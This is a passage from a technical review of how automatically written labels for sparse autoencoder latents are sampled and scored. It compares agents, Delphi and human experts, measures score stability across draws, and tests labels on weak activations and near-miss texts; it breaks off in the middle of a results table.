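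Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are of this kind, and they call every automatic label for them wrong. That judgment is too harsh if you only want to know when a latent fires, because latent 11's label predicts that quite well. The problem matters more for steering, which means amplifying a latent to change what the model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable sparse autoencoders are and how well they steer a model.

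Output tokens can also help with latents that have no activating examples to sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia lists as never active, based on the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. A single token after the beginning-of-sequence token was often enough.

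### An agent that could request more examples

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct the faults they had found. It also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it could investigate a latent over many steps. It could look at the top examples, examples from each quantile, random examples, or texts similar to the activating ones. It could also write its own test sentences, see which tokens the latent promotes, steer the model, and score a draft label.

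This clearly helped on some latents. The agent found the paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed for latent 20, and the television nouns for latent 6. For another latent, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These did not activate the latent, so the agent worked out that it responds to recorded evidence rather than to the word "video".

The researchers compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 latents from the same dictionary. The experts could use everything on Neuronpedia, including tests with their own prompts and steering. The last column gives the number of latents on which each method had the best label.

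| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Averaged over three tests, the experts scored 67.6%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%, which puts the experts 16 points behind Delphi. The post's summary shows a gap of 26 points because it compares the experts' detection score, 58%, with the averages for the other two.

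The agent and Delphi scored about the same, so access to a richer set of examples did not raise the scores. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the agent differed from Delphi in many other ways and often used its tools badly. On latent 7, it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times to gain two points. It seldom tried steering, which does not improve detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because those scored well.

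Cost is another obstacle. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, which would come to roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for the whole dictionary. Delphi could label the same dictionary for about $3 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimate for labels by Llama 70B.

### Why the experts' labels scored badly

According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the experts scored badly because they were more thorough. A latent's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The experts tried to cover these too, so their labels included qualifications that the scorer, again Claude Haiku 4.5, had difficulty applying. Alternatively, their labels may have been worse at separating activating texts from others.

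The scorer was probably at fault for latent 1. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection. According to the expert's label, the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%.

If the test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a score of 97.5% means the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating ones as containing "so far" or something like it. The expert's label also covers that phrase, so a scorer that applied it literally should have accepted nearly all the same texts. The other phrases in the expert's label are too rare in ordinary text to cause many false alarms. The expert's label should therefore have scored almost as high as Delphi's.

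A score of 59% means recall and specificity add up to only 1.18. Perhaps the scorer accepted any text containing the word "to" from the label, which would include most English passages. Or it may have rejected texts that didn't contain all the phrases. The post gives only the combined score, which fits either mistake.

Latent 7's low scores are also hard to explain by a bad label alone. The expert described the latent as grammatical words in nonstandard uses, and the researchers' manual tests supported that label. It scored 30.5% in detection and 26.5% in fuzzing, both well below chance, so the scorer seems to have found a real difference between the texts but applied it in reverse.

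But two latents are too few to settle the question for all 27. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better because the experts wrote them to meet the five criteria that the two researchers had set. Nobody asked people to sort the test texts using both kinds of label. If a latent's weakest activations follow no rule, a clause written to cover them will also cover other texts, and the label really will be a worse classifier.

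The embedding scores are consistent with both explanations. The experts came within two points of Delphi on the embedding test, which could be because no scorer had to apply their labels or because the test is lenient towards narrow labels.

Rescoring the same labels with a stronger model, or with the qualifications removed, would help to separate the two explanations. This matters for the choice of sample because an explainer shown weak activations may qualify its label more. If scorers handle qualified labels badly, detection scores will be too low for broad samples. But the buffer latent's label from a random sample, a list of loosely related words, still scored 0.93 with Llama 70B as the scorer.

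### Scores by token concentration

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the 27 latents by token concentration, the share of a latent's activations that fall on its most common token. A latent that fires almost only on "however" would have a concentration near 1. The table gives average scores over the three tests.

| Type of latent | Concentration | Latents | Best score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
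|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| Moderate | 0.2–0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| Broad | 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Diffuse | Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best score falls by 15 points from narrow to diffuse latents. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the autoencoder itself limits the scores, since many latents may have no clean one-sentence description. The table doesn't support their claim that the gap between methods grows as latents become more diffuse. The experts trail by 22 points on narrow latents and 17 on diffuse ones, and the agent and Delphi stay within about four points of each other throughout.

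Picking the best of the three labels for each of the 27 latents would have raised the average score to 85.5%, less than two points above Delphi's own average. This is consistent with a ceiling on the scores, but one small model wrote all the automatic labels, and a stronger explainer might find patterns that it missed.

Concentration doesn't fully determine how hard a latent is to label. The label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% and 99% on one latent, although it covers a dozen words. "Function words in narrative text" scored only 39% and 68% on another. Month names form an obvious category that a scorer can check, while almost any story is full of function words.

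The choice of sample probably matters least for narrow latents. If one token accounts for half of the activations, a random sample of 40 will include it about 20 times, and a top sample will often include it too. For a diffuse latent, a random sample of that size will include the most common token fewer than four times on average, and the explainer will have to work out what many different tokens have in common. The 27-latent experiment can't confirm this, because nobody labelled the same latents from different samples.

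### Frequent latents

All of these percentages and averages count every latent equally, however often it fires. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this can be misleading. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and fires on a share $f_i$ of tokens, the plain average over $M$ latents and the average weighted by frequency are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_f = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

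Their extreme example is an autoencoder in which most latents each detect one particular pair of tokens, while a small number of uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. If 15,900 latents score 0.95 and each fire once in 100,000 tokens, and another 100 score 0.55 and each fire on a tenth of all tokens, the plain average score is 0.95, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.56. About ten latents are active on a typical token, and nearly all of them are among the 100 poorly explained ones.

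Smith and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 131,000-latent dictionaries they trained for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They gave the explainer a mixture of top examples, examples from every quantile and random non-activating text. Latents that fired more often got lower scores. Unweighted averages showed no clear pattern across different kinds of autoencoder, but weighted averages did, and they recommend reporting both.

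The audit's 38% may therefore be too low for someone who looks up the latents active on a piece of text. If the faulty latents fire twice as often as the others, 55% of the labels that person sees will be faulty. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report how often their fifty latents fire, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The same applies to the comparison of samples on Gemma 2 9B, in which Paulo and colleagues counted each latent once. The choice of sample changes little for rare latents, but a frequent latent may have tens of thousands of activating examples, and the forty strongest can be very different from the rest. Weighting by frequency would give more weight to the latents where the choice of sample matters most. This could enlarge the small advantage of broad samples or reverse it, depending on whether frequent latents behave more like the buffer latent or the food latent.

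## How much a label's score depends on the draw

The comparisons so far give each latent one label per sample. A second draw by the same rule would give the explainer different texts, and it might write a different label with a different score. A gap between the scores of two labels for one latent therefore means little unless it is larger than the gap a second draw would produce. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this effect and found that a latent's score on one draw poorly predicts its score on the next.

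### Five draws from one pool

The experiment covered 239 latents from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 159 from Apertus 8B. For each latent, the researchers drew ten texts at random from the 100 with the highest activations, and did this five times. Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models, wrote a label from each draw and then scored the label.

All five draws came from the strongest texts, so the experiment measures noise within top sampling and doesn't compare top samples with random or stratified ones. Two draws of ten from a full pool of 100 share one text on average, so each draw gave the explainer almost entirely new examples.

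Besides detection and fuzzing, the researchers used simulation, which tests how well a scorer can predict activations from the label, and purity, a score from *FADE* (2025). To measure purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label. The score is high if the texts that clearly express the label also have the highest activations.

### Intraclass correlation

Suppose that each score is the sum of the latent's long-run average and some noise that changes with every draw. Let $\sigma_r^2$ be the variance of the long-run averages across latents, and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance of the noise. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

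$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that a latent gets the same score on every draw, and a value near 0 means that the scores are almost all noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the standard way to estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)\,W}.$$

Here $W$ is the variance of a latent's scores around its own mean, averaged over latents, and $B$ is $k$ times the variance of the latents' means. An invented example with four latents and two draws shows how the calculation works.

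| Latent | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.650 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In this example $W$ is 0.0031 and $B$ is 0.0042, which gives an ICC of 0.14. The average score is the same on both draws, but latent D falls from first place to third.

The real values for detection are about as low. The table also shows how much the average score over all latents varied between the five draws.

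| Score | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Average score, Pythia | Average score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.178 | 0.071 | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.349 | 0.162 | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Simulation | Near or below 0 | Near or below 0 | −0.12 to 0.52 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Purity | Near or below 0 | Near or below 0 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.61 |

Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.5 poor, and all of these are well below that. But an ICC can be low either because the noise is large or because the latents hardly differ. Detection scores on Pythia have a standard deviation of about 0.056 across latents. With an ICC of 0.178, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the noise and only about 0.024 for the lasting differences between latents.

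The test uses ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so noise of 0.05 amounts to only one changed judgement. The low ICC therefore reflects the short test and the latents' similar scores, as well as any real change in the labels.

### When a whole draw shifts

Simulation and purity have a different problem. Their average scores changed a great deal between draws, so nearly all latents must have scored higher on some draws than on others. For each score, ranking the five draws by their average gives the same order on both models. The chance of this would be one in 120 for each score if the draws were unrelated. Something in the procedure, perhaps a random seed that all latents shared, probably made the test easier on some draws.

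Liljequist and colleagues warn against using this version of the ICC when whole rounds of measurement shift, because the shift lowers the estimate and can make it negative. The published averages allow a rough correction. For simulation on Pythia, the variance between the draws' averages is about 0.057, compared with about 0.072 between latents within a draw. With five draws, an ICC of zero would correspond to about 0.16 once the shift is removed, which is still poor but similar to the value for detection.

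One Pythia latent shows how much the shift matters. Its five labels are all about algebraic equations, but their simulation scores are 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Subtracting each draw's average leaves 0.05, 0.46, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.05, so only the second score still stands out.

### Which latents come out on top

Researchers often use scores to pick out the most interpretable latents, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether different draws pick the same ones. They took the $k$ latents with the highest scores on each of two draws and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. For two random sets from $N$ latents, this overlap would be about

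$$\frac{k}{2N - k}.$$

They report the observed overlap as a multiple of that, which they call the lift. A lift of 1 is what chance would give.

For detection and $k = 10$, the lift was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. On Pythia, the top tens from two draws therefore shared about one latent, compared with about half of one expected by chance. On Apertus, they shared about 0.6, no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing had higher lifts, 6.19 on Pythia and 4.52 on Apertus, so the top tens from two draws shared two to three latents.

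On Pythia, the ranking changes from draw to draw while the average score barely moves. The noise in detection is about twice as large as the lasting differences between latents, so the top ten are mostly latents that had a lucky draw, and others replace them on the next one. Ties make the ranking even less reliable, because the score moves in steps of 0.05, about one standard deviation. Many latents near the top must therefore have exactly the same score, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

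Van der Ben and colleagues report that stable averages hide unstable rankings. Across draws, this description fits detection and fuzzing, but the averages for simulation and purity were also unstable.

### Corpus, explainer and wording

The researchers also varied the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), the wording of each label (three paraphrases) and the type of autoencoder (three types). The table gives the percentage of the resulting variation that came from each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

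| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The shares are approximate because the researchers estimated them from experiments that only partly overlapped. Draws have the largest share for simulation and purity, though the shifts between draws probably account for much of that. For detection, the corpus matters more than the draw. A new corpus can change what a label describes without making it wrong. For example, one Pythia latent got labels about bacteria and disease from three of the corpora and a label about computer viruses from the GitHub code.

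Of the four scores, fuzzing varies least across draws, but van der Ben and colleagues judge it unreliable overall. A paraphrase keeps a label's meaning, so it should not change the score. When Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases, the ICC was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, but only 0.24 for fuzzing. The fuzzing scores are also barely better than guessing, perhaps because the wrong marks are on activating texts, as in EleutherAI's early version.

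Comparing the wording of labels doesn't reveal unstable scores. The researchers measured similarity with text embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. On Pythia, the average similarity was 0.89 for labels from different draws, compared with 0.85 for different explainers and 0.84 for different corpora. Three of the five algebra labels have the same wording, but their simulation scores are 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

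When the same label gets different scores, the label can't be the cause, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test texts are the main source of the noise. The paraphrase results support this, since detection and simulation scores hardly changed when all versions of a label were tested on the same texts. The remedy would be a longer test, because choosing better examples for the explainer would not remove this noise. The experiment did not score all five labels of a latent on one large, fixed set of texts, which would show how much the labels themselves differ in quality.

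### Limits of the experiment

The activating texts in the detection test were the ten strongest, so the experiment hardly tested whether labels also fit weaker activations. The draw of examples could matter more on a test that includes weak activations, because only some labels written from a top sample would happen to fit them.

The corpora were also small, each with 10,000 texts of 32 tokens. In the comparison of corpora, only 130 of the 244 Apertus latents that were active on the Pile sample had at least ten activating texts. If a latent has fewer than 100 activating texts, drawing from the strongest 100 is the same as sampling at random from all of them.

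Only Gemini Flash scored the labels in the comparison of draws, so the results may partly reflect its biases. Some evidence suggests that the scorer matters less than the draw. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train sparse autoencoders, scored its labels with both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. For each training method, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94. But two models from the same family may make some of the same mistakes, and a correlation doesn't show whether one model scores higher than the other by a constant amount.

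### A small gap between sampling rules

On Gemma, labels from broad samples score 0.02 to 0.04 higher than labels from top samples in detection and fuzzing. For a single latent, the noise that van der Ben and colleagues found is larger than this difference, but averaging over hundreds of latents nearly eliminates the noise.

With detection noise of 0.05 on Pythia, the difference between two scores of the same latent has a standard deviation of about $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.07$. If a broad sample truly improved every label's score by 0.03, the improvement would be clear over 500 latents, because the noise in the average difference would be only about $0.07/\sqrt{500} = 0.003$. For any one latent, though, the better label would score higher only about two times in three. A researcher would need roughly 23 draws with each rule to be reasonably sure which was better for that latent.

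These figures are only a guide to Gemma, because Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 200 texts instead of 20, which reduces the noise. But the real effect of a broad sample also varies between latents, so the uncertainty in the average is greater than 0.003. The differences for the buffer and food latents, 0.19 and 0.35, are much larger than 0.07. Chance may have exaggerated them, because the researchers picked those latents as clear illustrations, but the labels differ enough to explain most of each difference.

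Averages for whole dictionaries do seem steady on Gemma Scope. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran a standard test of labels five times, with different random seeds, on a 65,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. It concludes that a single run can reliably detect differences well below 0.04.

Psychologists have found the same combination in experiments on people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, ask why robust effects give such unreliable scores for individuals. People find it harder to name the colour of blue ink when it spells "red" than when it spells "blue". *Reliability and statistical power* notes that even a small group shows this effect, while a person's score often changes a lot from one test to the next.

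### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking that scores are stable before interpreting them. Their check is to repeat the evaluation several times while varying one factor, preferably the draw, because it is the easiest to repeat. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. Van der Ben and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, since a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

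None of the paper's own four scores passes the ICC test across draws. Fuzzing passes the lift test on both models. Detection narrowly passes the lift test on Pythia for the top ten, but fails for the top twenty and on Apertus.

Averaging over draws would help. The average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

which reaches 0.5 after five draws for detection on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. That average describes how well top samples of ten work for a latent. Someone who wants to know whether one particular label is good should test that label on more texts instead.

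Repeated draws can also show whether the label itself is stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the data many times, reruns the labelling method on each version, and reports how often the method returns each concept. With free-text labels, a researcher would have to group those with the same meaning before counting them. If half of the draws for the buffer latent led to labels about chemistry and the other half to labels about computing, a user would know that neither label is complete.

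The reporting checklist has five items:

- the corpus, with its size and the kind of text in it;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, for instance ten from the strongest 100;
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

The Gemma comparison only partly meets this standard. Paulo and colleagues name their corpus and explainer, but they don't give the size of the pool their top sample came from, and they report no repeated draws or measure of stability for that sample. The checklist itself omits which model scored the labels and how the researchers chose the test texts, even though the choice of test texts alone can reverse a ranking.

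## Testing labels on weak activations and near misses

Labels from broad samples do slightly better on Gemma Scope because they cover more of the weak activations, although they also cause more false alarms. The standard test doesn't show whether the extra coverage is worth the false alarms. If a latent's weak activations have nothing in common, broadening the label to cover them helps little. A loose label may also match many near misses (non-activating texts that resemble activating ones), which random web text almost never includes.

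### Weak activations without a label

When a label has low recall on weak activations, either the label is wrong or there is nothing to describe. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity with intruder detection, a test that uses no label. A judge sees five texts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent and come from the same decile of activation strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If judges beat that rate with texts from the lowest decile, those texts must have something in common, even if nobody has described it.

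The active tokens are marked, and the intruder has marks on random tokens, about as many as the other texts have on average. This may make the task a little easier than it should be, because a latent's active tokens are sometimes next to each other, while random marks are usually scattered.

The latents came from four TopK autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves, using about 10 to 20 sets of texts for each, without knowing which decile a set came from. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

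Language models gave similar results. Across the 56 latents, the models' accuracy correlated with the human judgments at 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two people's judgments correlated with each other at 0.87 on a smaller set. People mostly did better than the models, so the models were probably not relying on patterns that a person couldn't see.

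Accuracy was up to 20% higher on texts from the highest decile than on texts from the lowest, but even in the lowest decile it was well above guessing. For the most interpretable latents, those with overall accuracy above 80%, it stayed above 75% in every decile, while for the others it fell more steeply. A broad sample therefore seems to give the explainer usable examples for the most interpretable latents, but for less interpretable ones it adds texts that are hard to group even when no label has to be written.

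In a second version of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent means the same thing at every strength, nobody should be able to find the intruder more often than by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it picked the right text about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

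The buffer latent from Gemma 2 9B suggests how this could happen. A text about Buffy stands out among four texts about buffers, but a text about buffers fits in among four texts with assorted words such as "Buffy" and "buffet". If many latents are like this, their strongest texts share something specific that the weaker ones lack. Paulo and Belrose did not investigate the reason for the difference, and the weak texts may simply have been too varied for any of them to stand out.

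They also tried to tell deciles apart with a small embedding model. Comparisons with the highest decile, where top samples come from, scored between 0.64 and 0.70. All other comparisons scored close to chance (0.5), even between deciles far apart.

### Transcoders and the weaker deciles

How quickly a meaning fades also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's latents therefore have to describe what the MLP does with that input. The researchers also introduced skip transcoders, which compute

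$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2.$$

The term $W_{skip}\,x$ handles whatever part of the MLP's work a single matrix can do, so the latents don't have to.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled each latent using a stratified sample of four examples from each of ten quantiles. The test used five activating texts from each quantile and 50 non-activating texts. The table gives average scores for about 500 latents per dictionary.

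| Language model | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Recall fell from the strongest quantile to the weakest for both kinds of dictionary, but more slowly for transcoders. Labels for transcoder latents also caused fewer false alarms. The rule for choosing examples, the explainer and the test were the same, so the difference must come from the latents. The difference is 4 to 11 points in detection, compared with 2 points between stratified and top samples on Gemma 2 9B.

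The researchers conclude that a transcoder latent probably keeps a single meaning over more of its range. If that is right, sampling only its top examples leaves out less, and sampling broadly is less likely to confuse the explainer, so the choice between them should matter less. No test of this seems to have been published. Llama Scope would be a good place to run one, since it has a transcoder for every layer.

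### Latents that miss similar texts

A label can describe a latent's activating examples perfectly and still predict its behaviour badly, because the latent may not fire on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu measured how often this happens on Gemma Scope in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples, made up of the ten strongest and five drawn with a preference for stronger activations. The model then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activated it.

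The prompt contained no label. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, and the researchers think this was because automatic labels are sometimes too general. This is further evidence that broad labels are common, although the researchers didn't report the size of the effect.

In a dictionary of a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24.

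A text could also fail to activate a latent because it was a bad imitation. To check for this, annotators blindly compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable", compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent.

One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific one fires instead. A latent for mathematics may stay at zero on a text about algebra because the dictionary also has an algebra latent. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents, and their average sensitivity is lower, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that depend on a longer context, which removed 79% of the latents in the widest dictionaries, so these averages describe the more common and simpler ones.

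Standard detection can't reveal low sensitivity. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 contexts fit a latent's pattern but only half of them activate it. A label that states the pattern exactly has a recall of 1. It also matches 100 of the 99,900 non-activating contexts, for a specificity of 0.999. Its detection score is almost perfect, even though half of the contexts it matches don't activate the latent. A different sample of activating examples would not help, because the problem shows up only in contexts that fit the pattern but don't activate the latent.

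### The case for ignoring weak activations

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which gives evidence that weak activations have little effect on a model's predictions, at least for neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many groups of neurons in a layer. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero at every token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that descriptions predict stronger activations more precisely.

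This supports Bricken and colleagues' 2023 argument for interpreting large activations first. If weak activations contribute little and are hard to describe, an explainer can reasonably concentrate on strong ones, which are all that a sample of top-activating examples contains.

But the result doesn't carry over directly to latents. A neuron has some value at nearly every token, so most of what Goodfire removed was faint background. A sparse autoencoder has already set its own background to zero, so removing the weakest decile of a latent's remaining activations might increase reconstruction error more.

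The 92.2% figure also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss on 23 open models and measured what share of the neurons had to be kept. For Gemma 3, that share was 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest. Goodfire had also left one group of neurons untouched because every token uses it. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons in Goodfire's model together, it had to keep 12% of them.

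An average over ordinary text may also hide cases where weak activations matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters objects that explanations should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on nonsense text, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

Someone who wants to predict every activation of a latent can't ignore the weak ones, even if they have little effect on the model's output. For example, if a monitor uses the latent, a label that covers only the strongest three deciles of activations misses 70% of the texts that will activate the latent.

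### Why random texts let broad labels pass

Goodfire's descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire, but that figure comes from a comparison with random text. Most detection scores have the same limitation, which is why a label like "the word 'stop'" can pass the test.

Suppose that a share $h$ of the non-activating test texts are near misses. Let $s_{rand}$ be the label's specificity on random texts and $s_{near}$ its specificity on near misses. Then

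$$\text{label specificity} = (1-h)\,s_{rand} + h\,s_{near}.$$

In the usual test $h$ is close to zero, so $s_{near}$ hardly affects the score.

This matters for the comparison of samples on Gemma 2 9B. In detection, labels from stratified samples gained about 0.04 more in recall than they lost in specificity. Write $g_{rand}$ for their loss in specificity on random texts and $g_{near}$ for their loss on near misses. If a share $h$ of the non-activating texts were near misses, the stratified sample's lead would be about

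$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.04 - h\,(g_{near} - g_{rand})\big).$$

If half of the non-activating texts were near misses, the lead would disappear once $g_{near}$ exceeded $g_{rand}$ by 0.08. For example, if top-sample labels rejected 5% more of the random texts, they would have to reject 13% more of the near misses to erase the lead. That seems quite possible, since a loose label should go wrong on near misses, but nobody appears to have tested labels from different samples on them.

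### Where near misses come from

A researcher can find near misses by comparing decoder directions. Latents with similar directions have similar effects on the reconstruction and often respond to related content. The researcher picks a neighbour whose direction has a high cosine similarity with the latent's, then collects texts that activate the neighbour but not the latent. Texts that activate both should be excluded, which EleutherAI's 2024 test on similar latents did not do.

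Another way to find near misses is to compare the texts themselves. In the version EleutherAI documents for Delphi, a small model turns activating and non-activating texts into embeddings, and a search index returns the non-activating texts closest to the activating ones. Choosing this method also switches on Delphi's optional explainer that reads near misses.

Searching by embedding and using neighbouring latents probably catch different mistakes. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an embedding search might return other pieces of advice, with or without the word "stop". A neighbouring latent might respond to "stop" in "bus stop", and its texts would show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Delphi's documentation suggests the same embedding model that Paulo and Belrose used, which they found largely insensitive to which token was active. Near misses from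 that model are therefore more useful for checking a label's subject than the specific word it names.

Neither method guarantees that a good label will exclude the near misses. If a latent has low sensitivity, some near misses will fit its pattern exactly, so an accurate label will cover them even though the latent doesn't activate on them.

### Scores on random texts and on near misses

An appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for the same labels on two kinds of non-activating text, random texts and near misses. The explainer read up to ten of a latent's strongest examples and five from each quartile, a mixture similar to EleutherAI's from 2024. The test used up to 50 activating texts from all quartiles, 50 random texts, and up to 50 near misses from latents with similar decoder directions.

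The study mainly concerns a flaw in how researchers evaluate autoencoders. A few entries in a language model's internal vectors can be so large that one direction accounts for most of the variation. Many latents then do little except reconstruct that direction. The study's remedy, called bypass, removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards. The researchers labelled latents from a standard autoencoder and a bypass autoencoder for each of eight language models. From each autoencoder they took the 100 latents whose removal raises the model's loss most, and 100 random ones.

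Two models took turns as the explainer, which wrote the labels, and the scorer, which tested them. The scorer estimated the odds that the latent was active on each text. A label's score is the share of pairs in which the activating text got higher odds than the non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell in both tables lists the standard autoencoder's score first and the bypass autoencoder's second. In the first table, Qwen2.5-32B was the explainer and Mistral Small was the scorer.

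| Language model | Random latents, random texts | Random latents, near misses | Important latents, random texts | Important latents, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 / 0.757 | 0.677 / 0.679 | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.411 / 0.633 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 / 0.737 | 0.641 / 0.657 | 0.566 / 0.737 | 0.539 / 0.618 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 / 0.755 | 0.668 / 0.646 | 0.551 / 0.732 | 0.475 / 0.621 |
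| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 / 0.799 | 0.700 / 0.694 | 0.568 / 0.757 | 0.527 / 0.636 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 / 0.818 | 0.670 / 0.705 | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.509 / 0.629 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 / 0.805 | 0.675 / 0.665 | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.780 / 0.599 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 / 0.806 | 0.708 / 0.695 | 0.800 / 0.760 | 0.679 / 0.623 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 / 0.801 | 0.675 / 0.680 | 0.761 / 0.768 | 0.620 / 0.602 |

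In the second table, Mistral Small wrote the labels and Qwen2.5-32B tested them.

| Language model | Random latents, random texts | Random latents, near misses | Important latents, random texts | Important latents, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
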